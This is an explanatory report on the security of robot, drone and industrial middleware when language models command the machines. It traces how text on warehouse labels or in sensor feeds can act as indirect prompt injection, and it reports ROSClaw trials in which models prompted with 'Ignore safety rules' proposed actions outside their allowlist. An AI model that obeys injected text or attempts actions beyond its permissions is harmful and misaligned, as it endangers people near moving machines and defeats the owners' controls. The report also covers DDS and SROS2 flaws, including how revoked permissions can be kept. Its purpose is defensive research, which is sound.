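# Security weaknesses of robot, drone and industrial middleware when language models issue the commands

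## How machines receive commands and what a language model adds

Middleware is the software that carries messages between the programs and devices that make up a machine or a plant. A robot needs it because separate programs read the camera, work out where the robot is, plan a path and drive the wheels, and they may run on different computers. Middleware gives these programs a common message format and a way to find each other. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) calls it the "plumbing", while *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) compares a robot's internal network to a nervous system. The second comparison is more useful for security because anyone who can send a signal on the network can move the robot, unless something checks the signal first.

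For most of the history of robotics, commands came from a person at a console or from a program written in advance. Developers now also connect large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, so that a machine can act on a request in ordinary speech or writing. Older research on middleware security mostly examines whether an outsider can insert a message. A language model adds another problem, because it is a legitimate sender that can be misled by its input.

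### Where the middleware runs

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is an open-source framework for building robot software, not an operating system. Each program in a ROS robot is called a node. Nodes publish messages on named channels called topics, and any node can receive those messages by subscribing to the topic. The robotics incubator Willow Garage popularised ROS as a research platform, and companies later built products on it. Its developers did not prioritise security, and according to Macenski and colleagues, the first version has no built-in security.

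ROS 2, the redesigned successor to ROS, sends its messages over the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a communications standard that military, spacecraft and financial systems also use. Besides topics, it has services for requests that need one answer and actions for long jobs, such as driving across a building. Actions report progress, and the requester can cancel them. ROS 2's *Basic Concepts* describes the core as "strongly-typed, anonymous" publish and subscribe, meaning that every topic has a fixed message format and that publishers and subscribers need not know one another. This makes a robot easy to inspect, since a developer can watch any topic by subscribing to it. Macenski and colleagues describe ROS 2 robots at work on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

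Most drones use MAVLink, a very lightweight protocol that Lorenz Meier released in early 2009 for low-bandwidth radio links. According to MAVLink's developer guide, version 1 adds only 8 bytes to each packet and version 2 adds 12. A ground station or an onboard computer sends commands such as "take off" or "fly to this coordinate", and the aircraft streams back its position, battery level and flight mode. The autopilot, the firmware that keeps the aircraft stable, receives the commands and carries them out. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports that the two main open-source autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, together run on millions of vehicles.

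The counterpart in factories and utilities is OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture), which lets machines from different manufacturers exchange data and commands with each other and with the software that supervises a plant. *OPC Unified Architecture* (2026), a brochure from the non-profit OPC Foundation, which maintains the standard, says that virtually all industrial controllers and supervisory systems include it. The brochure lists users from the carmaker Renault to the operator of Austria's motorway tunnels. The Foundation is promoting its own standard, but the range of users is wide. A program can use OPC UA to read a temperature or to send a machine a command.

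### Four protections, and the gap between two of them

Authentication means checking who sent a message. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device", often as a condition for giving access. Authorization means checking whether that sender is allowed to take the requested action. Integrity means that nobody has altered the message on the way. Encryption scrambles the message so that only the holder of the right key can read it, but it does not establish that the sender should be obeyed. OPC UA has mechanisms for all four, and an administrator can set permissions for individual data points.

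Authentication verifies who sent a message, and authorization determines what that sender is allowed to send. This distinction matters most in what follows. For example, a warehouse robot might run a small program that monitors the battery and holds a valid digital certificate, which proves its identity to the middleware. If an intruder takes over the program and makes it publish a command to run the wheels at full speed, the message passes authentication, because it really did come from the battery monitor and nobody altered it on the way. The middleware then checks what the battery monitor may publish, finds only battery readings, and drops the message. With authentication alone, the robot would carry out the command.

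In ROS 2 a designer can write such rules as policies that define, in the words of Macenski and colleagues, "who can communicate about what". A policy can allow the navigation program to command the wheels, but it doesn't cover whether a particular trip is a good idea. The program can therefore send the robot to the wrong end of the building without violating any policy.

### The traditional chain

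In the older arrangement, an operator at a control station picks a destination on a map and presses a button. The station turns this input into a structured message, the middleware carries the message to the machine, and a controller there converts it into motor currents.

A well-run installation checks something at each stage. The station asks for a password. Its screen offers only certain buttons and fields, so the operator cannot ask for a thing the designers never thought of. The middleware, if somebody has switched its protections on, checks which program is sending and whether it may send this kind of command. The controller enforces limits on speed and force and stops for an obstacle. (How often the middleware's share of this is actually in place is another matter, and for every one of these protocols researchers have found installations where it was not.)

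The operator's understanding of the job's purpose is another check, though it appears in no protocol. If a stranger tapes a note to a crate asking for it to go out by the back door, the operator reads the note, finds it odd and perhaps asks a colleague. The note never reaches the control station, which has no field for it. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, contrasts conventional robots, which take in structured goals, sensor data and calls to fixed interfaces, with robots run by language models, which may also take in free-form instructions, text in their surroundings, web content, stored memories and messages from other machines.

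### Agents, tool calls and MCP

A language model on its own only produces output for somebody to read. Granados (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, says the model suggests a list of steps and "you become its hands". Developers give the model tools so that a person doesn't have to carry out the steps. A tool is a function in another program, such as "look up a stock number" or "drive to a location", with a description that the model can read. A tool call is a structured request in the model's output to run one of these functions with given values.

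A language model agent is a model run in a loop with such tools. Ramos Silva and Burke built their own loop for drones, and it is typical. Their program sends the operator's request and the list of tools to the model, runs whatever tool calls come back, sends the results to the model, and repeats until the model's output marks the mission complete. The model can affect the aircraft only through ordinary software that acts on its output, and a designer can put a check in that software.

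Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The protocol's overview (Model Context Protocol, 2025) distinguishes three parts: the host is the application that contains the model, a client inside the host manages the connection, and a server offers the tools. MCP is attractive because a robot maker can describe a machine's functions once and any MCP application can then use them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year. Few of those downloads have to do with robots, but a robot that uses MCP inherits the protocol's conventions.

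Some of those habits worry security agencies. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance issued in May, describes a protocol in which authorization is optional and many implementations omit authentication entirely. It also warns of implicit trust, where one component accepts another's output as valid without checking it. The July release of MCP tightened authorization and aligned it with the login systems that large companies already use, so part of the criticism may be out of date for those who have upgraded. Implicit trust is harder to fix with a new version because it depends on how people assemble the parts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* singles out machine learning, language models and agents because connecting them to industrial equipment raises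 more complicated safety and security questions than connecting older statistical methods does.

### A box, a robot and a request

Suppose a warehouse worker types "Take the box on bench 4 to packing" into a tablet. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) trace a request through a very similar system, a ground robot that receives its plans from a model in the cloud. They have not yet tested their analysis on a physical robot, but it shows where the checks are.

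The request first goes through the tablet, which checks the worker's login and perhaps whether this worker may give the robot jobs. The tablet can also check that the request has an acceptable form, but it cannot distinguish a hostile sentence from a normal one.

Next, the host application builds the prompt, the complete input for the model. The worker's sentence is a small part of the prompt, which also includes the developer's standing instructions, a description of what the camera sees, notes from earlier jobs and the list of tools. In the system that Nagaraja and colleagues describe, the program that assembles the prompt passes on whatever it receives.

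The host sends the prompt to the model, which often runs on another company's servers. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the traffic, and an access key identifies the paying customer, but neither checks what the prompt contains. The model returns a tool call that names the function for moving an item and gives bench 4 as the start and packing as the destination. Any judgement about whether the job makes sense happens at this step and depends on the model's training.

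The server that offers the tool now checks the call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) says the server must validate inputs and control access. Here, that includes checking that the function exists and that "packing" is a place on the map. If a value is out of range, the server returns an error message, which the client should pass to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. These checks catch invalid calls, but a call that named the loading dock instead of packing would have passed, since the loading dock is a real place where the robot often goes. *Tools* also recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any tool call. A warehouse that asked someone to approve every trip would lose much of the benefit of the robot.

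The program behind the tool is a ROS 2 node, which sends the destination through the middleware to the navigation node as an action. With security switched on, the middleware confirms that the message comes from that node, that nobody has changed it and that the node may set destinations. These checks identify the program that sent the command, but the command would not ordinarily carry the worker's name, the worker's original sentence or a record of what else was in the prompt.

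Finally the controller plans a path, keeps to its speed limit, watches for people in the way and drives the motors. The robot reports its progress, and the host adds the report to the next prompt. Liu and colleagues point out that a false message on a ROS topic used to mislead perhaps one control program, but now the host may turn it into text and give it to the model as trusted evidence for the next plan. A weakness in the middleware can therefore corrupt the system that sends the commands as well as the machine that receives them.

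Each stage in this example checks something, but the box may still go to the wrong place. Nagaraja and colleagues found no component between the user interface and their robot that independently checks whether the model's plan is safe.

### Why a label can act as an instruction

Prompt injection is text or other input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker uses the channel meant for requests, for example by typing into the tablet with a stolen login. It is indirect when the instructions are in material the model reads while working, such as a printed label on a box in the warehouse. Placing that label takes brief access to the shelf, but no password or network connection.

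David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why a model would obey a label by comparing the problem with an older flaw, SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a form field, such as the box for a surname, and a careless website runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never treats the surname as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts what comes next in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and that sequence contains the developer's rules, the worker's request and the label.

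The robot's sensors worsen the mixing of descriptions and orders. A camera system turns a label into words, or into a representation that the model handles much like words. A speech recogniser does the same for a voice in the aisle, whether it belongs to the supervisor or a passer-by, and a page from a supplier's website is already text. No component has to malfunction for this to cause a failure. Liu and colleagues stress that the failure occurs when the system treats a description of the world as an order, even if the camera has read the sign perfectly.

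The robot has to read labels to find the right box, so telling it to ignore them would not help much. Some labels should even change what it does, as "fragile" should make it slow down. Filtering out malicious-sounding text is not enough either, because "deliver to the loading dock" sounds harmless. Whether the robot should treat that sentence as a command depends on who wrote it and what that person is allowed to decide, and the prompt seldom contains reliable information about either.

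Developers can train models to rank their instructions above text that merely looks like an instruction, and they can mark outside material as data. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder but doubts that they will ever eliminate the vulnerability. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker can try to get it to use privileges the attacker lacks on his behalf. He advises limiting what the system can do by means that do not depend on the model, and considering leaving the model out where the remaining risk is intolerable, which is a serious option for a machine that moves heavy objects among people.

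Little research covers the point where language models meet middleware. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, which runs to mid-August 2026, only 6 of 58 attack records and 2 of 61 defence records deal with middleware, networks and outside services. The interface through which a model issues actions appears in 29 of the attack records and 46 of the defence records. These figures count papers, so they don't show how dangerous the neglected subject is. With so few papers on it, much of the evidence has to come from two groups of cases, those in which a machine's middleware accepted commands from strangers and those in which its language model was the weak point.

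When an operator worked the control station, a valid command was fair evidence that an authorised person wanted the machine to move, unless a password had been stolen or the operator had made a mistake. In the warehouse, a valid command shows only that a particular program sent it and had permission to do so. The intention behind it may have been the worker's or that of whoever printed the label, and the message sent to the machine would look the same in either case.

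## ROS 1: robots found open on the public internet

ROS 1, the first version of ROS, does not check which program sent a command, so a valid command is even weaker evidence of who sent it.

Every ROS 1 system has a central program, the master, which keeps a register of nodes and topics. A navigation node that needs laser readings gets the publisher's network address from the master, then contacts the publisher directly. The master also holds the system's parameters, which are shared settings such as the values that tune an arm's movements. It accepts requests from any program that can reach it over the network, so a stranger can connect a laptop as another node, read the camera feed, send commands to the wheels or change a parameter. Messages travel as plain text. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, describes network isolation as the primary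 defence.

The designers of ROS 1 left security out on purpose. *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018) reports that the designers had no clear model of the threats and were not security experts. The choice suited a research robot on a laboratory's private network, where anyone who could reach the master was probably a colleague. For remote access, the Open Source Robotics Foundation recommended a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that makes a distant computer part of the local network. Every PR2, an early research robot, shipped with a VPN set up. But ROS 1 does not detect when a network stops being private, so a robot with a public address runs as it did before and its owner gets no warning.

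### The Brown University scans

To find out how often this happened, DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University scanned the roughly 3.7 billion public addresses of IPv4, the older internet addressing system, three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They spread each scan over seven weekdays to keep the traffic low.

A stray command could move a robot, so the team scanned in stages, each covering fewer machines than the last. They first looked for computers that accepted connections on the master's default port, then discarded those that seemed to answer on every port. Next they sent an ordinary web request, which a ROS master answers with a characteristic error. They sent ROS queries only to the machines that passed all these checks. With these passive queries, they requested the names of topics, services and parameters, the ROS version and, if there was one, the file describing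 the robot's body. The team did not subscribe to any camera or publish any command.

The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 exposed systems, of which 19, 13 and 12 appeared to be robots. The systems were in 28 countries, and over 70% were on the networks of universities and research institutions. The first scan also found 37 systems running simulators, another 37 that had a master with nothing attached, and 24 that showed only sensors. Across the scans, the team saw signs of robot arms, drones, a research version of a surgical robot and a mechanical fruit fly used in experiments on real flies.

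These labels are based mostly on names. DeMarinis and colleagues counted a host as a robot if its topics suggested at least one sensor and one actuator (a part that moves or acts, such as a wheel motor) and nothing suggested a simulator. A topic with "gripper" in its name suggests a hand, but the team could not confirm that a hand was attached without connecting to it. They matched hosts between scans mainly by machine name, which is not always unique, and found 41 in all three scans and 48 in two. Of these, 25 changed category between scans, depending on what the owner was running. For that reason the team gave no grand total. In a press release, Brown University (2018) described up to 19 "fully operational robots", but the team wrote only that the names make real hardware likely.

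To test whether an open master gives control of a robot, the team got permission to try it on Herb2, a mobile robot with arms at the University of Washington. Its operators had put it online for an important demonstration. From the other side of the country, the researchers watched its camera at about 1.5 frames a second, made it speak and turned its neck. They needed help to turn the neck, because ROS rejects a service call unless both sides have the same definition of the message format, and the laboratory had never published that file. This check is meant to ensure compatibility, and it would not have protected a robot with standard interfaces. The laboratory told the researchers afterwards that some out-of-range neck positions could have damaged the robot.

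The scans also found two of the team's own robots, a drone and a two-armed Baxter. The team had opened access to the Baxter through the router for an earlier project and forgotten to close it, which left the robot reachable for several months. When they tested it from outside, they could send it arm positions and change its control settings, but the router blocked the sensor data coming back, so an attacker could have moved the arms without seeing whether anyone was standing next to them.

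### Vacuum cleaners and decoys

Chen, Der and colleagues repeated Brown's scans with nearly the same method for *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, a paper for a vehicle security symposium in February 2024. Their three scans, between September and November 2023, found 202, 196 and 185 exposed ROS 1 systems, an average almost 60% above Brown's. Most of the increase came from cleaning robots, which averaged about 57 per scan and were absent from the earlier results. Without them, the counts were 146, 131 and 135, close to those of six years earlier. The share on research networks had halved to about 35%, which suggests that exposure was spreading from laboratories to homes and businesses.

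Chen and colleagues classed most of the systems they found as "likely physical", a broader category than Brown's "robot". It includes every system without signs of a simulator, so it would also include a master with nothing attached, which Brown counted separately. About 82 systems per scan were "likely physical" and otherwise unidentified. The evidence for the cleaning robots is stronger, since whole groups of them had nearly identical hostnames, sensors and room-cleaning functions.

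There seems to be no newer internet-wide count of ROS 1. Official support ended in May 2025, so the remaining machines no longer get routine fixes. Continued support would not have closed this hole, because the open master is part of the design. An owner has to isolate the robot, put a firewall or VPN in front of it, or move to ROS 2. ROS 2 has no master, but the survey of four-legged robots cites a count of over 643 publicly reachable DDS services, so moving to ROS 2 does not by itself take a robot off the internet.

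Chen and colleagues also set up honeypots, decoy systems that record whoever connects to them. They placed 38 on cloud servers around the world and ran the standard ROS tutorial on each, in both ROS versions, in which one node sends short text messages to another. Over November and December 2023, the decoys received more than 4,000 packets from over 220 addresses, but the team saw no malicious scan aimed at ROS. None of the traffic to the ROS 1 port used the ROS master's protocol. More than 400 packets looked like probes for remote-desktop software, some visitors tried remote logins, and one tried to exploit Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library, before running an aggressive web scan. On the ROS 2 ports, most packets came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and one came from the Technical University of Denmark.

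One could object that the decoys were dull, since a tutorial has no wheels or camera. But a visitor would have had to query the master to find that out, and on ROS 1 nobody did. The better objection is to the size of the sample, which was a few weeks on cloud addresses that a careful attacker might skip. Brown's evidence is thinner still: the team had one listening machine, and it recorded only their own scan. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project* page likewise reports no observed attacks. (Chen and colleagues believed theirs was the first ROS honeypot study, but the Brown paper cites one from the DEF CON hacker conference in 2012, which exposed unencrypted messages and unprotected ports.)

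An exposure count shows how many ROS masters responded to a scan on the days it ran, and what an outsider could have tried. It does not show whether anyone else connected. The count can be too high because it may include honeypots that look like robots. Chen and colleagues removed only their own honeypots from their count. SecurityWeek reports a study in which about 15% of the industrial control systems visible online in April 2024 appeared to be honeypots, rising to 25% by January 2025. The count can also be too low because a scan misses robots that are switched off that day or sit behind a router. A robot behind a router still accepts commands from any device on its own network, including an infected laptop.

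A quiet period in 2023 is also weak evidence about 2026. The security consultancy IOActive (2026) argues that attackers once needed specialist knowledge of ROS and embedded systems, and that this barrier "no longer exists". IOActive has an interest in the claim, but the Brown team did take over Herb2 mostly with ordinary ROS tools.

### Rosbridge

Web pages cannot normally use ROS's own protocols. Rosbridge is a ROS node that translates between those protocols and JSON, a plain-text data format, which it exchanges with web pages over WebSocket, a long-lived connection used for live updates. A phone or laptop with no ROS software can then read a robot's topics and publish to them. All the traffic passes through one port, which is easier to protect than the many that ROS 1 opens. Brown's project page suggested Rosbridge to users who wanted better security.

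DeMarinis and colleagues describe Rosbridge as offering encryption, key authentication and a filter on which topics clients could reach, all optional and off by default. One scan in November 2017 found 15 open Rosbridge servers, 11 of them on cloud providers' networks.

The changelog (ROS, 2025) shows how the defaults came about. The developers added authentication in 2013 through a separate package, rosauth, which according to the ROS Wiki checks clients against a secret stored on the server. A January 2017 release added filters for topics and services, which at first blocked everything the user hadn't listed. A contributor who saw no topics thought the software was broken and changed the default so that everything worked "out of the box". In August 2021 the maintainers removed authentication from the ROS 2 version because nobody was maintaining rosauth for ROS 2 and they considered the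 feature "old and not commonly used". The filters remain, but ROS Index, the package directory, lists them as empty by default, and according to the changelog an empty filter means no check. Anyone who follows Brown's old advice on a ROS 2 robot today gets a bridge without its own authentication and has to put a VPN or something similar in front of it.

Rosbridge also hides the original sender, because other nodes receive every web command as a message from the Rosbridge node. Even on a ROS 2 system with security switched on, the middleware would check Rosbridge's publishing permissions rather than the sender's, and a designer who wants the web page to do many things must give Rosbridge broad permissions.

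### Connectors for language models

Several published connectors between language models and ROS use this bridge. The best example is ROS MCP Server, which links any MCP application to ROS 1 and ROS 2 robots without changes to the robot's code. PyPI's *ROS MCP Server* page, for a September 2026 release, tells users to "just add the rosbridge node". The model can then discover topics and services by itself, publish to topics, call services and set parameters. In one demonstration, Claude tests the gripper of a production industrial robot and finds a fault. The page describes no access control and lists permissions among the features contributors are invited to add.

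A smaller project, hieutachi's *rosbridge-mcp*, documents more, although one person maintains it part-time. Four of its eleven tools can change something on the robot. A read-only mode blocks publishing and action goals and limits service calls to a fixed list of harmless ones. The maintainer strongly recommends this mode for a first session with real hardware, but it is off by default. Support for authentication and encryption on the Rosbridge connection is still only planned, and the maintainer has asked for a security-minded reviewer.

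*LEO-RobotAgent* (2025) describes a system with a web interface for talking to the model, in which Rosbridge carries the user's messages. Dialogue, robot commands and tool feedback are all sent over ROS topics. If the bridge were open to the internet, a stranger could send messages to the model as easily as commands to the motors.

Connectors can also bypass Rosbridge. ROSA, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calls ROS's own tools directly. *Enabling Novel Mission Operations and Interactions with ROSA* (Royce, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) states that ROSA comes only with modules for observing a robot, and that developers must add physical control. But it also lists built-in tools that stop nodes, call services and change parameters, which is enough to affect movement on many robots. Developers can give ROSA a blacklist of nodes, topics and services, but this protects only what they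 list. Permission layers and stronger user authentication are ideas for future versions.

By contrast, *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) uses an allowlist. It can use Rosbridge, and did when the team compared four models. The model gets information about everything on the robot, but a separate check blocks any topic, service or action not on the list, and any direct speed command above a limit. On the team's small wheeled robot, the list allowed driving, navigation goals and reading sensors. The team then gave each model 100 trials with prompts such as "Ignore safety rules". GPT-5.2 proposed at least one forbidden action in 9 trials, and Llama 4 Maverick did so in 43.

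The paper reports that ROSClaw intercepted 100% of these actions, but that is true by definition, since an action counted as forbidden only if the check had blocked it. The differences between models are more informative because they show how many forbidden actions a check may have to block when somebody swaps the model. The check also covers only commands sent through ROSClaw. A laptop that connects directly to the same Rosbridge server bypasses the allowlist and the speed limit, so the server needs its own protection however strict ROSClaw's checks are.

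## ROS 2 and DDS: security that exists but must be switched on

ROS 2 can block unauthorized computers that ROS 1 would accept, but its security features are off by default. These features come from the security specification of DDS, the standard that carries ROS 2 messages, and a set of tools called SROS2 turns them on. *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the default traffic between nodes as plaintext, as in ROS 1. To secure it, an owner has to create keys, write rules and copy files to every robot.

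### Certificates, two signed files and encryption

The DDS specification covers authentication, access control, cryptography, logging and data tagging. ROS 2 uses only the first three.

The owner first sets up a certificate authority, which in practice is a private key for signing files and a public certificate that lets every robot check the signatures. Each participant, which is a program's connection to DDS, then needs its own key pair. Usually each node has its own participant, although ROS 2 lets nodes with the same configuration share one. The authority signs a certificate that ties the participant's public key to its name, using the same X.509 format as websites.

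Then the owner writes two kinds of rules. A governance file applies to a whole domain, a logical network whose members can find one another. It sets, for example, whether outsiders may join and how much of the traffic to encrypt. A permissions file applies to one participant and lists which topics it may publish to and which it may subscribe to. The authority signs both files. If an intruder edits the battery monitor's permissions to add the wheels' topic, the signature no longer matches and DDS rejects the file.

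When two participants meet on the network, each checks that the authority signed the other's certificate and that the permissions cover the topic. They then agree on keys and encrypt their messages with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. A node can still try to publish to any topic, but the DDS participant underneath it, rather than SROS2, refuses any attempt the permissions don't cover.

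A signature on a permissions file proves that the owner approved the file at some point, but not that the owner still approves it. Deng and colleagues built two attacks that exploit this.

### Setting it up, and who does

SROS2 handles most of the cryptography for the owner. Its command-line tools generate the keys and files and put them in a keystore, a folder with a fixed structure. The owner copies the relevant part to each robot. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2025) calls this part a security enclave, which consists of a private key, a certificate and a permissions file that names the nodes it is for.

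Developers must still do the tedious work of deciding which node needs which topic, and decide again when the software changes. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* cites research in which this burden led teams to give up on security altogether. The survey also reports, without giving a figure, that security is only partly configured in many ROS 2 systems, so their developers think they have protection that they lack.

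There seems to be no published count of robots that run SROS2. The nearest evidence is two small polls in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, neither of which measured SROS2 use. Of 52 ROS users who answered in 2019, about a quarter had security audits done. At a ROS-Industrial conference in 2020, 93% of 28 respondents thought that somebody could hack their robot, and those who had taken measures had mostly protected the edge of the network. People who answer a security poll probably care more about security than most, so these numbers may overstate how much attention the field gives it. An internet scan would not give a reliable count either, because a DDS service can answer a discovery message from an unknown sender even with its security on.

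Attackers can also target the SROS2 tools themselves. The survey of four-legged robots describes a 2025 demonstration by Severov and colleagues in which a doctored copy of the tools leaked the keys while creating them. An attacker could then join the network with valid credentials even if the owner had configured everything correctly.

### Six implementations, 13 vulnerabilities

DDS is a specification with several commercial and open-source implementations, and ROS 2 can run on more than one of them. In 2021 Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues, from the security firms Trend Micro, TXOne Networks and Alias Robotics and the DDS developer ADLINK, examined the six most common. Their paper, *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, reports 13 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, which the industry uses to track such flaws.

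The group found most of the 13 vulnerabilities by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of malformed input until something breaks. They fuzzed the functions that unpack incoming network messages, since those handle data from untrusted senders. Five of the 13 let somebody on the network crash or overload a node with a malformed message, and some of these might have let an attacker run code. Another four were in the code that reads configuration files. These threaten developers more than running robots, because somebody has to load the bad file first.

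The remaining four are the same flaw in the standard, found in four products. To make itself known on the network, a DDS participant announces the address where others should reply. The standard requires them to reply there but includes no check that the address belongs to the sender, so an attacker can direct the replies at a third machine. Maggi and colleagues found this almost by accident while building a tool to read DDS messages. Depending on the product, the replies amounted to between 2 and 33 times the attacker's traffic. The worst cases on the internet exceed 10,000 times, but a robot's internal network has far less spare capacity. DDS Security does not prevent the attack because it leaves these announcements unprotected.

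The group drove a simulated robot among obstacles and crashed the DDS software under one of its nodes. The laser sensor kept measuring, but its readings reached the control program late or not at all. The group repeated the test on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled research robot, with a different DDS product and stuffed toys as obstacles. The robot did not detect the toys in time to stop. An attacker who cannot forge commands may therefore still cause a collision by delaying or blocking sensor readings.

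The group also scanned the public internet for a month and found the 643 exposed services that the survey of four-legged robots cites. The services were in 34 countries, with more than half in China, and their replies leaked 202 private network addresses. At least 68 services ran outdated versions. The count covers DDS services of any kind, not just robots. DDS also runs in telephone networks, power plants and air traffic control, and some of the replies appeared to come from a Swedish internet provider's broadband equipment. Unlike the Brown team, Maggi and colleagues decided against probing further to identify each machine, because an unexpected message might have set something in motion.

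The vendors' fixes, as Maggi and colleagues listed them, were uneven:

| DDS product | Vulnerabilities in the study | Status in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Fast DDS | Misdirected replies | Partial mitigation in the development version |
| Cyclone DDS | Two in configuration files | Fixed in 0.8.1 |
| OpenDDS | Misdirected replies; two in network messages | Fixed in 3.18.1, replies only mitigated |
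| Connext DDS | Misdirected replies; one in network messages; two in configuration files | Fixed in 6.1.0, replies only mitigated |
| CoreDX DDS | Misdirected replies | Partial mitigation after 5.9.1 |
| GurumDDS | Two in network messages | Unpatched |

The paper's introduction states that the vendors had patched or mitigated everything, but its entry for GurumDDS contradicts this. Fully fixing the misdirected replies would require changing the standard. *Cybersecurity in the ROS 2 communication middleware*, the researchers' announcement to the ROS community, explains that no vendor made the change alone because its product would no longer comply with the standard, and customers pay for products that work together.

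Open Robotics, the non-profit that maintained ROS, told the trade publication Robotics 24/7 that "most or all of the issues have been addressed" and that nobody had documented an attack in the wild. It said that three of the CVEs concerned OpenDDS, which ROS 2 did not support, and another three concerned GurumDDS, which few people used. Katherine Scott, its developer advocate, added that the flaws were in individual vendors' products, "not core ROS libraries or the DDS specification itself". Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, a co-founder of Alias Robotics, replied that he could still exploit several flaws in the current ROS 2 and that some of the fixes did not work.

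Both sides had interests to defend, as Alias Robotics sells security software for robots. Scott's point about the headline number was fair, since a robot runs one DDS product, not six. But she was wrong about the specification. It also matters little to a robot's owner whether the faulty code belongs to ROS or to the library that ROS loads by default.

### One malicious robot in a secured fleet

An owner can install every patch in that table and still have the problems that Deng and colleagues found in the design of SROS2. They assumed that the owner had switched it on and configured it correctly. Their attacker controls one robot in a fleet, has its genuine certificate, and can read and change its files, but cannot forge certificates or break the encryption. Such an attacker is realistic enough, since a robot may have a bug, its developer may have installed a malicious package, or it may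 belong to another company that shares the building.

The team used model checking, in which a program explores the states a simplified model of a system can reach and reports any sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to model in full, so the researchers mapped the functions involved in communication and removed those that only handle errors. This left 89 functions, of which 23 were critical. From these they built a model with an owner, nodes and DDS participants.

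They took six rules from ROS 2's official threat model. The central ones concern agreement between the owner's decisions and what DDS enforces. For publishing, the rule is

pub(i, j) = ppub(i, j) at all times,

where pub(i, j) is 1 if the owner currently allows node i to publish on topic j and 0 if not, and ppub(i, j) is the permission that the node's participant actually applies. A matching rule covers subscribing. The checker needed only a sample project with two nodes and two topics to break both. The method is good at finding real violations and makes no promise to find them all, so four flaws is a minimum.

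Two weaknesses in ROS 2 security let a robot keep using old permissions after its owner changes them. First, SROS2 replaces the old permissions file but does not revoke it. The old signature stays valid, so a robot that has kept a copy of the file can go on using it. Second, DDS reads the permissions only when a participant starts, so a robot can keep the old policy in force by not restarting its node.

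The other two flaws leak information. By default, SROS2 encrypts the content of messages but only signs the outer layer, so observers can still see which nodes are communicating. In most of the official ROS 2 projects that the team examined, the permissions files contained far more than their node needed, including other nodes' access rights. Developers copy such examples, and because any robot can read its own file, each robot can then learn part of how the whole system is set up.

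Deng and colleagues first tried the attacks on simulated fleets. At an airport, a cleaning robot received new permissions for each area it was sent to and kept the old ones, so it could eventually operate the automatic doors in every area it had cleaned. It shut them, and the other robots could not finish their work. On a campus, one robot reported false positions on behalf of a second robot, and the control station planned a route that took the second robot into an obstacle. In a clinic, the attacker only eavesdropped, and worked out which robot was patrolling between the nurses' rooms and which was guiding visitors.

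The physical test used three TurtleBots running warehouse software from Amazon. With obstacle avoidance off, the attacked robot hit walls and other robots. With it on, the robot stopped because the station's route contradicted its sensors. Stopping is a much better outcome than crashing, and it resulted from a check on the robot itself that was unrelated to DDS.

The fixes were partial. The paper's abstract reports that the latest SROS2 includes the suggested mitigation, but according to the body, the maintainers had only added instructions for manual certificate revocation to the testing version of ROS 2, and no complete, automatic solution existed. Patches for the readable outer layer had existed for some time but had not reached the main version. Owners can fix overly informative files without a patch by writing narrower ones.

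The researchers also built a Python library that encrypts each message separately from DDS. The sender encrypts the message with a one-time key, encrypts that key for each intended recipient, and signs the result. A robot with an outdated permissions file can still receive the data but cannot read it, and recipients discard messages from senders who are not on the owner's current list. When the researchers repeated their three physical attacks, all three failed. The library does not stop a robot from flooding the network, and it adds another set of keys to a system that many owners already find too laborious.

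### Programs that share a robot

Xia and colleagues studied attacks from a program on the same robot rather than from a neighbouring robot. Outside code often has this access, since 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they examined used packages from outside developers, often for important jobs such as planning.

ROS 2 is supposed to confine such a package. When one node starts another, the new node inherits the first one's restrictions. But the restrictions belong to a separate object, the context, and the team found that ordinary packages could reach internal functions that create a new context with different settings. ROS's own command-line tools routinely do this. A node can therefore start a second node that isn't bound by the first one's restrictions.

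How much this achieves against SROS2 depends on which keys the node has. A node that only turns off its own security should be unable to join a properly configured domain. A node that obtains another node's enclave is a more serious threat, because SROS2 checks the name of the node using an enclave, and a node can take any name. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot with no rights over the doors opened one that only a delivery robot should have been able to open. The paper describes in detail how the robot escaped the network isolation that separated it from the doors, but reports in only one sentence that a similar experiment also got past SROS2.

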